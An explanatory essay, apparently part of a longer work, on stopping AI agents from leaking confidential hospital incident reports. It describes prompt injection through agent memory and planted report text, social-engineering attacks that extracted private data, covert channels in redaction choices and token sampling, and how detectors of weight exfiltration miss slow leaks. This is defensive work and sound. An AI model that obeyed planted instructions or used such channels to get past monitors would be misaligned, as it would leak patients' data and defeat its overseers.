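An agent's memory can carry an attack from one day to the next. In an example from Girrens and Wang, an agent saves an invoice on Monday, and the invoice contains an attacker's bank account. On Tuesday the user asks the agent to pay "the invoice we discussed yesterday". If the agent reads its notes back as ordinary text, the attacker's data becomes part of the new request.

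SPA stores each result with its label and shows later planners only a description, such as "invoice from Acme". The software retrieves the contents and their original label when it carries out the plan. When a later task needed a stored result that was available, SPA found and used it 89.9% of the time with label checks and 95.4% without them.

The checks still reduced the share of tasks completed in this multi-request test from 62.5% to 35.3%. Most of the loss came from plans that used untrusted data in an action that required trusted data. Many legitimate tasks do this. For example, paying an invoice means acting on a number that somebody else wrote. SPA also refuses an unsafe plan without letting the planner revise it, because the planner could otherwise keep changing a bad plan until one version passed.

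APPA makes the opposite choice and tells the agent how it could proceed after a block. Before each call runs, it checks the call against the label that the context would have afterwards. This matters for tools that read and send in one step, such as one of Kravchenko and colleagues' test tools, which reads a confidential ledger and emails it to someone outside. A check that considered only what the agent had read before the call would allow the email. APPA also checks the data that a tool returns before the agent sees it, in case the tool's description was wrong.

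If APPA blocks a call, it looks for a permitted way forward:

- The agent can complete a step that the policy requires first, such as recording a case number.
- A person or program with the right authority can approve the call. The approval covers that exact call once and does not change any label.
- A registered program can transform the data, for example by redacting it.
- A disposable copy of the agent can read the restricted data and return an answer from a fixed list.

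The disposable copy takes on the strict label, so the main agent can keep its old one. The software then discards the copy. The hospital's agent could use one copy for each of its 10,000 reports and collect only a category from each, such as "wrong dose" or "fall". The fixed list of categories limits how much a copy can pass on, but a copy that follows a planted instruction can still choose a false category.

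Kravchenko and colleagues ran 6,600 tests on simulated office tasks and a public set of threats to agents. With APPA, agents completed 64.2% to 91% of their tasks, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs. If those runs were independent, the true success rate of such attacks is probably below about 0.23%, but someone who studied the hospital's own policy could design a different attack. The tasks differ from SPA's, so the higher completion rates do not prove that APPA is more useful.

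### The exceptions that let information out

The ward manager was allowed to read report 212, but the researcher is not allowed to read any of the originals. Every answer, redacted report and summary meant for the researcher inherits a label that forbids sending it, and can leave only if it is declassified. Labels are useful here because they force everything through declassification, but they cannot determine what should be declassified.

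The guarantee is weakest for registered transformations, which Kravchenko and colleagues include in the trusted computing base. If the hospital registers its redaction model as one, the model could leave the mention of the chapel organ in Mr Webb's report, and APPA would release the report without breaking any of its rules. The proof would still be correct, because it assumes that the redaction works.

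Ordinary software can decide some exceptions. It can restrict an answer to "yes" or "no", and a database can refuse to release figures about very few people. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (Summers, Mohammed and Wu, 2025) describes a tool that adds such rules to every database query. One rule drops any row of results based on fewer than three people if a member of the public is asking. The agent cannot omit or override the rule, and applying it added almost no time to most queries in an early test. The hospital could set the minimum at ten, but someone could still learn about one patient by subtracting one permitted count from another.

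Checking a redacted report requires judging what it means. The hospital can leave this to a second model, or it can avoid free text where possible by having the agent choose from a set of disclosures decided in advance.

### Asking a second model

The agent that talks to an outsider should not also decide what that outsider may learn. Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, tested a defence that told an agent to get consent whenever someone requested private information. They got round it with messages that did not look like requests for private information. In one attack, the outsider shared a document and asked the agent to fill in its part. In another, the outsider mixed true and invented records and asked the agent to clean up the list, and the agent's refusal to delete certain entries showed which ones were real. These attacks obtained 43.8% to 75.6%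 of the protected items, compared with 1.9% to 3.0% for the attacks that the defence's designers had used.

Shim and colleagues built FlowSeal, which puts a separate program between the agent and every tool that writes or shares data. The program labels records by where they came from and checks who will receive the output. When a check depends on meaning, the program uses a model that cannot see the conversation to compare the protected records with the proposed output. An outsider therefore has no direct way to persuade this model that the task is harmless.

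FlowSeal reduced leakage to between 0% and 3.3% across eight kinds of attack. Agents using it completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best of the other defences. In a test with real Gmail and Notion accounts, the attack with the mixed list obtained 34.7% of the protected items from an agent with an earlier defence, but none from an agent with FlowSeal.

These results assume an honest agent, tools that work correctly and no prompt injection. The hospital cannot rule out prompt injection, because a member of staff can plant text in a report and the judge has to read the report to make its comparison. The judge may also miss an indirect clue, as the models that rated Clio's summaries did in Annamalai and colleagues' tests.

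A judge might do better if it knew which parts of the input had shaped the output. Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026), in *GIF*, measure this influence instead of assuming that every word affects every other. A language model represents text as lists of numbers. GIF calculates how much the model's probabilities for the next word would change if the numbers for one passage changed slightly. Near the original text, it treats the model as a noisy channel,

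Y = AU + N

where U is the small random change to the passage, A describes how sensitive the output is to it, N is random noise with a variance of 1, and Y is the observed result. If each number in U has variance τ, the information that gets through is

½ log₂ det(I + τAAᵀ) bits

where I is the identity matrix. The more sensitive the output is to the passage, the larger this value becomes.

In one example, a job applicant's CV contained a hidden instruction to recommend hiring at a salary of $200,000. GIF attributed 82 bits of influence on the agent's recommendation to that instruction and 27 to the employer's own criteria. Software can then show a judge the influential passages instead of the full record. This improved the score of a small model, Qwen 3 8B, by up to 17% on a measure that weights recall more heavily than precision. The small model matched or exceeded GPT-5.5 at less than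 an eightieth of the cost.

Štorek and colleagues proved in the proof-checking language Lean that their measure does not underestimate the influence of sufficiently small changes, under certain assumptions about the model. The proof does not cover large changes, so it cannot rule out a tampered model that reacts to a rare trigger. The hospital also cannot count the measure's bits against its 20-bit limit for 20 answers. If a model is almost certain the answer is "yes", a slight change to the report may barely affect its probabilities, yet the "yes" still reveals a fact. Someone must still choose how much influence is worth checking and trust the judge's decision about that influence.

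### Listing the permitted disclosures in advance

*MNC* (Minimum-Necessary Communication; Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) starts from what the recipient needs. In its example, one agent knows why a user is unavailable, and another agent, which has to schedule a meeting, needs only a time that works. Removing the word "medical" from the explanation may not hide the reason, because a pattern of weekly absences can still reveal it.

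An application's developers therefore list the forms a disclosure may take, such as a full explanation, a redacted summary or a single time slot. Software rejects the forms that break the rules or leave out something the recipient needs, and then picks the one with the lowest estimated risk. It also attaches a contract that limits later use. For one of the researcher's questions, the contract might read:

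| Term | Value |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Answer approved question 7 |
| Recipient | The researcher |
| Permitted content | "Yes" or "no" |
| Lifetime | Until the hospital sends the batch of answers |
| Other destinations, including logs | None |
| Storage in the agent's memory | Not allowed |

The software checks these terms whenever an agent sends, forwards, logs, stores or retrieves the answer. Anything derived from the answer can have stricter terms but not looser ones. An extended version adds up the estimated risk of successive disclosures and stops releasing information when the total reaches a set limit. If no form of the answer is acceptable, a trusted program can do the calculation privately, or the system can decline or ask the user.

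Xu and colleagues compared MNC with a system that released the same short messages without contracts. The two gave similar protection at the moment of release. Afterwards, the system without contracts allowed unauthorised forwarding, logging and long-term storage, and retrieval of messages that should have expired. MNC blocked all of these. The main tests ran 200 scenarios on each of three small models, so they show little about how well the method works with the most capable agents.

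These contracts don't work outside the hospital's trust boundary, because the hospital's software cannot prevent the researcher from forwarding an email. They are more useful inside it, where they can keep an agent from copying a patient's details into a log or passing them to another agent that doesn't need them.

MNC relies on the developers' list, the test of what the recipient needs, the estimate of risk, and every message passing through the software that enforces the contracts. A mistake in any of these can cause a leak. But the hospital can inspect a list of permitted disclosures before the agent reads any reports, which it can't do in the same way with a judge model's future decisions. The list is therefore the better choice for yes/no answers and tables of counts. Each of the 50 redacted reports still needs a separate judgement.

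The hospital should give its agent no general access to email, the web or the command line. One tool can place proposed releases in a queue, and that tool should accept only approved answers, tables of noisy counts and plain-text reports without links. The agent can then read whatever the task requires, and even if it follows a planted instruction, it can send data out only through that queue.

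## Building a small checker around an untrusted model

Everything the agent tries to send now goes into one queue, so the hospital needs something at the end of it to decide what passes. A short program can do part of this job, because checking a result is often much easier than producing it. Relying only on a second language model would leave the hospital with two components that nobody can fully analyse.

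### Why checking can be easier than producing

Suppose an untrusted program has to find the largest number that divides both 1,071 and 462. It answers 21 and adds two more numbers, −3 and 7. A checker can confirm the answer with a few small calculations:

- 21 divides 1,071 (51 times) and 462 (22 times).
- −3 × 1,071 + 7 × 462 = 21.

Any number that divides both 1,071 and 462 also divides the left side of that equation, so it divides 21 and cannot be larger than 21. The check does not depend on how the program found the answer.

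*Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) surveys programs that work this way. A *certifying algorithm* takes an input x and returns an output y and a *witness* w, which is evidence that y is correct for x. A separate checker reads x, y and w and accepts or rejects y.

A yes/no answer can have a witness too. Suppose the hospital asks whether it can divide its staff into two shifts so that no two people who have quarrelled work together. If the answer is yes, the witness is the two lists of names. If it is no, the witness is a ring of an odd number of people, each of whom has quarrelled with the next. Their shifts would have to alternate around the ring, which is impossible with an odd number.

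McConnell and colleagues describe a bug that shows why this matters. The software library LEDA had a program that tested whether a network could be drawn flat without any lines crossing. The program used a method that had been proved correct. In 1993 a researcher sent the developers a network that the program had declared impossible to draw this way, along with a drawing that did it. The developers had made a mistake in programming the method, and they took several days to find it. They then began to write programs that supply evidence for their answers.

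*Trustworthy Graph Algorithms* (2019) points out that, with this arrangement, an error goes unnoticed only if the program gives a wrong output and the checker fails to spot the invalid witness. The checker can also be simple enough to prove its code correct mathematically. *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (2013) develops a method for such proofs, because the full programs are too complex to verify. A checker may still reject a correct output if the witness is faulty, so users sometimes lose a good answer.

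*Proof-carrying code* applies the same idea to software from untrusted suppliers. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996), the core of an operating system publishes a safety policy, and anyone who wants to run code inside it must attach a formal proof that the code obeys the policy. For small programs that filter network traffic, checking the proof took 1 to 3 milliseconds, and the code then ran without further checks. The supplier does the harder work of producing the proof.

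These methods show that an output is correct, but a correct output can still leak confidential information. A program that divides staff into two shifts can leak one bit through its choice of which group works mornings. A witness can leak much more. In the example with 21, infinitely many other pairs of numbers, such as 19 and −44, would have worked as well as −3 and 7, so a tampered program could hide a long message in the pair it picks. The hospital should check witnesses inside the secure environment and never release them.

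### What a short program can decide

A certifying algorithm needs an exact definition of a correct output. Some of the hospital's requirements have one and others do not:

| Release | A short program can check that | Someone must still judge whether |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no answer | The output is exactly "yes" or "no" and leaves at the fixed time | The answer is true |
| Table of causes | Every cause is on the agreed list, and enough reports carry that label | The model labelled the reports correctly |
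| Redacted report | Every unmasked word matches the original, and no listed name or record number remains | The remaining words identify someone |
| Summary in free text | It is short enough and contains no links or listed names | A paraphrase reveals a diagnosis |

A hospital report might say that a patient "takes her insulin before meals". The ​report doesn't contain the word "diabetes", but most readers will infer that she has it. The hospital can add "insulin" to a list of forbidden words, but it cannot list every phrase that implies an illness.

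A witness can sometimes reduce how much someone has to judge. If the agent answers that an infusion pump did fail on a children's ward, it can also give a report number and a sentence quoted from that report as the witness. A short program can confirm that the report comes from a children's ward, dates from last year and contains the sentence. Someone then has to judge one sentence instead of 10,000 reports. A "no" has no such witness, because supporting it requires showing that none of the reports describes a pump failure.

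McConnell and colleagues prove that every deterministic program with a formal proof of correctness can, in principle, supply a witness without becoming much slower. That does not help with redaction, because nobody has a formal definition of text that does not identify a patient.

### A redaction checker that allows only masks

The hospital can make most of a redacted report checkable by not letting the model write any of it. In the following design, a program splits the report into numbered words. The model returns only pairs of whole numbers, which give the first and last word of each span to hide. The program does the rest:

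```
redact(report, spans):
    words  = split(report)
    hidden = positions of listed names and record numbers in words
    for each (first, last) in spans:
        require 1 <= first <= last <= length(words)
        add first, first + 1, ..., last to hidden
    output = empty list
    for i = 1 to length(words):
        if i is not in hidden:
            append words[i] to output
        else if i - 1 is not in hidden:
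            append "[REMOVED]" to output
    return output, joined by single spaces

send(report, spans, text):
    require text == redact(report, spans)
    release text
```

If a condition after `require` is false, the program stops and holds the report back. The program itself masks listed names and record numbers, and the model can add masks but can't remove those. The program also merges neighbouring hidden words into one mask, so the model can't send a signal by splitting a span into pieces. The function `send` runs at the end of the queue, on the exact text that is about to leave, so the hospital doesn't have to trust whatever software handled the text in between.

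In the first sentence of Mr Webb's report, the program finds his name and record number. Suppose the model marks the day and month, the word "record", the phrase about the chapel organ, and the ward. The result is:

> On [REMOVED] 2025, [REMOVED] who had fallen [REMOVED] received 50 mg of morphine instead of 5 mg [REMOVED]

This is less informative than the earlier version of the report, which said "an adult ward" and used a numbered placeholder for the patient. The hospital can restore both details without weakening the check by writing tables that map each ward to its type and each listed name to a placeholder. The program looks up the replacements, so the model still writes nothing.

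The design guarantees that every word in the release, apart from the masks, comes from the original report and appears in the original order. The model cannot invent a dose, swap two drugs, add a link or hide a message in its choice of synonyms. It can still change the meaning by masking a word. If it hides "not" in "was not given naloxone", readers may draw the wrong conclusion, although they can see that something is missing. The program also copies anything a staff member planted in the report, so it should use a fixed rule to mask links.

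The design does not guarantee that the model marks the right spans. If it marks nothing, the phrase about the chapel organ goes out and every check passes. Jeon and colleagues found that masking also removes fewer sensitive facts than rewriting does, so the hospital still has to test the results by attacking them.

The model can also still signal through its choice of what to hide. If a report has n spans that a reasonable redactor might either hide or keep, the model's choices can carry up to n bits. Ten such spans in each of the 50 reports can carry up to 500 bits, enough to single out 15 people from everyone in the world. Each rule that the program can apply by itself, such as hiding every ward number, removes some of these choices. The program can also hide a phrase everywhere if the model hides it once.

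### TrustGuard: a checker for a whole processor

Even a perfect redaction program depends on the computer that runs it. A faulty or sabotaged processor could alter the text after the program had approved it. Modern processors are too complex to verify in full, and even a small flaw can compromise security. One attack can break RSA encryption on any processor that multiplies a single pair of 64-bit numbers incorrectly.

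TrustGuard, which Zhang, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Architectural Support for Containment-based Security*, designed, puts a small chip called the Sentry between a computer and everything outside it. The software is trusted and carries a digital signature, while the processor and memory are untrusted. Output leaves only if the Sentry confirms that it results from running the signed software correctly:

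1. The processor runs the program and sends the Sentry a record of its work, including the result of each instruction.
2. The Sentry repeats each calculation and compares the results.
3. It checks data from memory against cryptographic codes, which would reveal any change made since the data was stored.
4. Output waits in a buffer until the Sentry has checked everything it depends on.

The Sentry can keep up with a faster processor because it already has the processor's claimed results. Suppose one instruction multiplies two numbers and the next adds 5 to the product. The processor must finish the multiplication before it can add. The Sentry can check both at once by using the claimed product for the addition. If the product is wrong, the check on the multiplication fails and nothing leaves.

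A prototype of the Sentry took 3,543 lines of Verilog, a language for describing hardware. A simple open-source processor takes 7,270 lines, and three faster designs take between 15,450 and 22,827. *TRUSTGUARD*, a dissertation on the same design, notes that only the Sentry and the physical gap around it have to be secure, so buyers could formally verify the chip or supervise its manufacture.

Zhang and colleagues measured the slowdown and energy use in a separate simulation with a different type of processor. Across 15 test programs, the processor completed 15.2% fewer instructions per clock cycle on average, or 14.2% fewer with a faster link to the Sentry. The system used 41% more energy. The Sentry ran at half the processor's clock speed, so it had to check instructions in parallel to keep up. When it could check only two at a time, the slowdown was 41.6%.

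TrustGuard does not prevent leaks through timing or energy use, and it does not check whether the signed software does its job well. If that software were a language model that failed to remove the chapel organ from a report, the Sentry would still confirm that the model had run correctly and release the report. The prototype also supports only a single processor core, which is far too little for a large model.

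Zhang and colleagues suggest getting around the size limit by having untrusted hardware do the heavy computation and produce a witness. The Sentry then checks only the short program that verifies the witness. This would suit the hospital well, since it could run its model on any machine and have the Sentry check only the redaction program.

### Recomputing what a model wrote

The Sentry can compare results exactly because a processor should give the same answer every time. But a language model normally picks each token partly at random. An attacker who controls the server running the model can choose among plausible tokens to encode a hidden message, and those choices will look random.

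The defence is to fix the randomness. The software draws its random numbers from a *seed*, a starting value that determines all of them. In one common method, the server should pick the token i with the largest value of

ℓᵢ + T × gᵢ

where ℓᵢ is the model's score for that token, gᵢ is a random number from the seed, and T sets how much randomness to allow. A verifier with a trusted copy of the model and the same seed can calculate which token should have come next at every position. It already has the finished text, so it can process all the positions together. That typically makes checking three to five times as efficient as generating the text.

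The match isn't perfect, because computers round their results, and adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. When two tokens are almost tied, this can change which one the model picks. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) found in *DiFR* that over 98% of tokens still matched. Where they differed, there were usually only two or three possible tokens. The method scores each mismatch by how far the chosen token fell short of the expected one, so an implausible choice counts for much more than a near-tie.

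DiFR is sensitive enough to show whether a provider is secretly running a cheaper model. It almost perfectly distinguished a model from a compressed version of itself within 300 tokens. A variant that compares compact fingerprints of the model's internal calculations needed only two tokens. Small deviations were harder to detect when the provider and the verifier used different hardware, because honest results then varied more.

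*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) uses recomputation to limit how fast a compromised server could smuggle out the model's weights. At each position, the verifier works out which tokens ordinary rounding differences could have produced. If there are k such tokens, an attacker can send at most log₂(k) bits there without being detected, and k is usually 1. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, this cut the information an attacker could smuggle out to under 0.5%. Stealing a one-terabyte model would then take more than 200 days instead of about one. The paper reports the false-alarm rate inconsistently, as below 1% in the abstract and as 0.01% in the list of contributions.

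Rinberg and colleagues left open how to combine evidence from many tokens. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) tested an alarm that went off at the first token the earlier method classed as dangerous. Within 250 responses, it had gone off falsely for nearly every honest server, and it missed every attack by an attacker who did not know the seed.

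They replaced it with a score that starts at 1 and changes after each response. The verifier multiplies the score by

1 + λ(A − q)

where A is 1 if the response contains a suspicious mismatch and 0 if not, q is an upper estimate of how often honest responses contain one, and λ is a stake that the verifier sets beforehand from earlier responses. If q is 10% and λ is at its maximum of 5, a suspicious response multiplies the score by 5.5 and a clean one halves it. For an honest server the score does not grow on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 200 is at most 1 in 200. Allowing another 0.5% for the risk that q is too low, the chance of any false alarm stays below 1%, however long the monitoring runs. The full test averages seven such scores for mismatches of different sizes.

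The new test caught every attack by a server that did not know the seed, typically within 6 to 14 responses. An attacker who knows the seed can hide data only in near-ties, and the test missed some of these attacks, including all those on Qwen3-30B-A3B that sent 0.03 bits per token. Stealing a terabyte of weights at that rate would take an enormous amount of text, but the 33 bits needed to single out one living person would fit into about 1,100 tokens, roughly the length of the hospital's two-page summary. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues likewise conclude that such slow leaks can expose small secrets.

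The hospital can tighten the check because it controls its own computers. Karvonen and colleagues note that on fixed hardware, suitable software can remove the rounding differences, so the verifier can require an exact match. The agent's server would then have no freedom to choose which spans to mark. The comparison needs very little trusted code. Cankaya's design, in which rival parties each own some of the checkers, also separates the powerful machines that rerun a model from the minimal trusted parts that compare results and control what leaves.

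Recomputation protects against a compromised server but not a compromised model. If someone trained the model to hide patients' details in its choice of masks, as Meier and colleagues did with ordinary text, the trusted copy will make the same choices and the results will match. Rinberg and colleagues explicitly exclude models designed to leak. Recomputation also works only if the logs are accurate and the attacker can't predict which responses the verifier will check.

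### Using another model as a checker

Comparing the output with the original cannot show whether "takes her insulin before meals" reveals too much. The hospital needs a reader to judge that, and another language model is the cheapest one available. It will catch some mistakes, but the hospital should be careful about how much it expects from adding more models.

Two models may overlook the same things, as Clio's privacy raters did in Annamalai and colleagues' tests, especially if they learned from similar text. A model that checks redacted reports may also read the same planted text as the model that redacted them, and a sentence such as "the safety officer has cleared this report for publication" could mislead both. Showing the checker only the proposed release helps if the release is a "yes" or "no". It helps less if the release is a redacted report, because any planted sentence that the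 first model left in is still there.

Suppose the hospital uses three filters, and each misses 5% of the details that would identify someone. As with Clio's layers, the combined miss rate depends on how often the filters miss the same details. The middle row of the table shows a case between the two extremes, where 1% of the details are undetectable to all three filters and the remaining misses are independent.

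| How the errors are related | Share of details all three miss | Missed out of 8,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.05³ = 0.0125% | 1 |
| 1% of details fool all three | 1.01% | 81 |
| Fully correlated | 5% | 400 |

A small shared blind spot therefore accounts for almost all of the leaks. In the middle row, adding a fourth filter with the same blind spot, or improving each filter on the details it already catches most of the time, would barely change the result.

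The hospital will do better with filters that work in different ways. It could combine a search for listed names, a model from another developer and an agent that tries to identify the patient. It should also measure how often all the filters miss the same detail, instead of multiplying their separate error rates. For example, staff could insert 300 invented identifying details into test reports. If none gets past all the filters, the combined miss rate for details of that kind is probably below 1%. This result is weak evidence about details the staff did not think to invent, or about text an attacker designs to fool every filter.

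### A model that may object but not approve

The hospital can use a fallible checker without depending on it if the checker can hold back releases but not approve them. Zhang's Agent libOS does this with an optional model that assesses requests for approval. The model reports problems from a fixed list and its confidence in them, and its output format has no field for "allow" or "deny". A reported problem can prevent an automatic approval or send the request to a person, but it can't satisfy a missing condition, loosen a label or give a final refusal. Only fixed rules can refuse a request automatically, and only when the request clearly breaks them.

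The advantage is easy to see if the release rule is written as

release = (all fixed checks pass) and (no unresolved objection)

If the model can only object to releases, adding it to the fixed checks can't let more information out. If a planted sentence causes the model to misclassify a report as harmless, the report must still pass the same fixed checks. The guarantees from those checks don't depend on the model, so it can stay outside the trusted computing base. The hospital loses this advantage if it relaxes the fixed checks because it has added the model.

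Adding models increases false alarms. If each of three models wrongly flags 5% of safe reports and their errors are independent, at least one model flags 1 − 0.95³, or 14.3%, of safe reports. That is about 7 of the 50 reports for the researcher, which is manageable. Across all 10,000 reports it would be 1,426, and a person would need nearly 240 hours to review them at ten minutes each. If the models' errors were fully correlated, only 5% of safe reports would need review, but the extra models would catch nothing new.

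Zhang's results do not show how large this drawback is in practice. In the tests, Agent libOS wrongly denied none of 119 actions, but that figure is for the whole system, which leaves the model off by default.

An attacker can also exploit the objections. Someone who wants to keep an embarrassing accident out of the research could add text to the report that makes the models object to it. A tampered checker can also leak information through its decisions, because each choice to pass or withhold a report can carry one bit if the researcher finds out which reports the hospital withheld. Having a person settle every objection, as Zhang's design requires, limits both problems if that person can overrule the model and release a safe report.

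## Proving to an outsider that a release is correct

The hospital runs its checks inside the secure environment, where the researcher can't watch them. If it answers that no infusion pump failed on a children's ward last year, the researcher has to take its word for it, and a hospital that fears a lawsuit has a reason to prefer that answer. The researcher might doubt it on four separate grounds:

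1. *Is the source genuine?* Did staff write these reports at the time, and has anyone altered them since?
2. *Is it complete?* Did the hospital leave out awkward reports?
3. *Did the agreed procedure run?* Did the agreed model, instructions and checks produce this release?
4. *Is the answer right?*

Proof that a procedure ran does not show that its answer is right. The table lists what each main method can prove.

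| Method | Genuine? | Complete? | Procedure run? | Answer right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment to all the reports | Unaltered since the commitment | Nothing dropped since the commitment | No | No |
| Redactable signature | Visible words match what the signer signed | No | Only that the hospital masked words and changed none | No |
| Hardware attestation | No | No | Yes, if the hardware is sound | No |
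| Separate checkers that must agree | Only with a commitment | Only if an independent device captured the records | Yes, if at least one checker is honest | Only as far as the agreed check is good |
| Random sample of committed records | Only with a commitment | No | For most records | Yes, roughly, if someone reads the sample |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Only with a commitment | Only with a commitment | Yes | No |

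### Fixing the reports before anyone asks about them

A *commitment* is a cryptographic fingerprint of data that lets someone check later that the data hasn't changed, without revealing the data now. Software usually makes one with a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short number, often 256 bits long. Changing one comma in the file gives a completely different number, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files that give the same number.

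The hospital can cover all 10,000 reports with a single fingerprint by building a *Merkle tree*. The software hashes each report, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one number, the root, remains. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains that the owner of such a commitment can later reveal the values at chosen positions and prove that they match the commitment. With 10,000 reports, the tree has 14 levels above them, so proving that report 212 belongs to the collection takes the report and 14 other fingerprints from the tree.

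The researcher should receive the root before choosing any questions. Otherwise the hospital could read the questions, remove some reports and commit to the rest.

Even an early root doesn't prove that a nurse told the truth, or that nobody deleted 30 reports about pumps the day before. The hospital can make deletions easier to detect by committing to its reports every day and giving staff a receipt with the fingerprint of each report they file. A nurse can then prove that their report is missing from the tree, but only if they kept the receipt and are willing to complain.

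Rowstron extends the commitment to everything that happens during an audit. The model that reads the files and the owner of the files each keep a running fingerprint of their exchange:

H₀ = hash(fingerprint of all files, ticket)

Hᵢ = hash(Hᵢ₋₁, request i, reply i)

Each value depends on all the earlier ones, so neither side can later drop, add or reorder a request without changing the final value, which both sign. The owner could still plant an instruction such as "ignore errors" in its own files to get a good verdict, but the chain ties the planted file to a signed record that a court could later examine. Rowstron relies on this record as a deterrent because the auditor has to read the raw files.

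### A redacted report that still has a valid signature

An ordinary digital signature covers a whole document, so masking one name makes it invalid. A *redactable signature* lets the hospital mask parts of a report and still prove that the rest is what the signer signed. One simple kind works like this:

1. When a nurse files a report, a program splits it into numbered pieces and draws a long random number for each.
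2. The program hashes each piece together with its position and its random number.
3. The hospital signs the list of fingerprints.
4. For a release, the hospital sends the visible pieces with their random numbers. For the masked pieces it sends only the fingerprints.
5. The researcher hashes the visible pieces, completes the list with the other fingerprints, and checks the signature.

Four of the pieces in Mr Webb's report might look like this, with invented and shortened fingerprints:

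| Text | Fingerprint | What the researcher receives |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 9c41 | Text and random number |
| Thomas Webb | 07be | Fingerprint only |
| who had fallen while repairing the chapel organ | e2d5 | Fingerprint only |
| received 50 mg of morphine instead of 5 mg | 5a18 | Text and random number |

The researcher calculates the fingerprints 9c41 and 5a18 from the text, adds 07be and e2d5, and finds that the signature matches the list. If the hospital had changed 50 mg to 15 mg, the last piece would have given a different fingerprint and the signature check would have failed.

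Without the random numbers, the researcher could hash every name in a phone book until one gave 07be. Mr Webb's seven-digit record number would be even easier to find, because a laptop can try all ten million possibilities in seconds. But if the agent chose the random numbers, it could encode a patient's identity in one, so a trusted program should draw them before the agent sees the report.

The scheme allows only masking, so a release can't introduce a phrase such as "an adult ward" that was not in the original. The program would have to add the type of ward as an extra piece before the hospital signs. Masked pieces also have the same fingerprints in every copy, so two people who receive different redactions of one report can tell they come from the same report and combine them. The hospital should therefore mask each report in the same way for everyone.

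If each nurse signed with a personal key, the signature would reveal who reported the accident. A single key for the whole hospital avoids this, but lets the hospital sign a forged report at any time. Publishing the root early prevents the hospital from passing off a new forgery as an old report.

### What attestation proves

The hospital can use a trusted execution environment to show that the agreed procedure ran. According to RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, this hardware encrypts data before storing it in memory and decrypts it only for computation. *Remote attestation* is a signed statement from the hardware about which program it loaded. RAND also uses "attestation" more loosely, for assurances about properties such as a model's fairness, so a buyer should ask which kind a vendor offers.

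Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, applied attestation to agents. A *guardrail* is a program that checks what an agent does or writes. Their system lets a developer prove that a reply went through a published guardrail while keeping the agent private:

1. The hardware hashes the program that contains the guardrail as it loads. The result is called the *measurement*.
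2. The private agent loads afterwards, and the program controls everything that goes into or out of it.
3. For each reply, the program hashes the request and the reply together, and the hardware signs this hash along with the measurement.
4. The user checks the signature, compares the measurement with one calculated from the published code, and hashes the request and reply to see that they match.

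*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes a similar system for judging grant applications. The recipient also supplies a fresh random number for the hardware to sign, which stops the other side from reusing an old statement.

Jin and colleagues tampered with the guardrail's code 10 times, the signed statement 100 times and the reply 100 times, and the user's check detected the tampering every time. The guardrails and the agent were 25% to 38% slower when run inside the protected environment.

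One of the guardrails, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54% of unsafe content, so an agent could attach a valid proof to the other 46%. A malicious developer can also study the published guardrail to find a way past it. Jin and colleagues caution against treating the proof as a proof of safety. In the hospital's case, the hardware could correctly certify that the agreed model redacted Mr Webb's report even if the redacted version still mentioned the chapel organ.

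The hardware also has weaknesses. According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to one widely used design, users must trust that AMD put no backdoor in the chip, protects its root keys, and left no exploitable flaw in the security firmware. The last assumption has failed at least once. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how attackers could use software alone to extract a root secret from the first generation of these chips. The chip derives its signing keys from that secret, so attackers could make a machine with insecure firmware appear up to date.

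Physical access is a worse problem for the researcher. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) reports that attackers can intercept the connection between processor and memory with equipment that costs less than $1,000, and that Intel and AMD both exclude such attacks from what they promise to prevent. If the hospital owns the machine, the party under suspicion has the physical access needed for such an attack. Attestation normally doesn't show where a machine is, so *Proof of Cloud* adds a statement signed by a cloud provider to show that the machine is in its data centre. The hospital and the researcher would then have to trust the provider instead.

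### A model as the trusted third party

*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible*, a Google paper, proposes using a model as the trusted third party, in an arrangement it calls a *Trusted Capable Model Environment*. The parties agree on a model, a prompt, the permitted inputs and the permitted outputs. To find out which of two people is richer, they could give the model each person's wealth as a whole number, tell it to write "first" or "second", and have software block any other output.

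The setup must keep no memory between uses and control the flow of information. Both sides must also be able to verify it, and the model must be capable and trustworthy enough for the task. The Google researchers say that current technology only partly meets these requirements. For example, they found that Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips could not guarantee that data in their memory stayed confidential, and that operators might have to switch the chips off and on to clear the memory.

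Cryptographic methods can't answer a question such as "Are these two groups working on the same idea?", because it has no exact definition. A model can answer it, but the researchers accept that this gives a weaker guarantee, because it depends on a judgement about the model.

They also gave Gemini 1.5 Flash 1,000 small networks of coloured points and asked, for each one, whether any two linked points had the same colour. It was right 35% of the time. It succeeded more often at writing a program to do the check. Newer models would do much better, but exact checks like this should still be done in ordinary code.

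The auditor in a box, a 2026 design with public code, is a working prototype of this idea. In the *plan* that both sides sign, every step is either a fixed program or a fixed prompt for a named open model. Both sides encrypt their data so that only the trusted execution environment can read it. A plan for the question about pumps could be:

1. A program checks the reports against the root that the researcher already has.
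2. The model reads each report and answers whether it describes a pump failure on a children's ward.
3. A program outputs 1 if any answer was yes and 0 if none was.

The last program is the *output filter*, and it limits the release to one bit per run however badly the model behaves.

The model may still be wrong, for example by mistaking a test in the repair workshop for a failure on the ward. The design lets the hospital appeal by submitting more context or a better question within a set time, and the box evaluates the appeal under prompts that both sides have signed. The designers reason that evidence to refute a false alarm always exists somewhere. Appeals work well for an organisation that the box has wrongly accused, but they help the researcher much less, because someone who doubts a "no" has no documents to submit.

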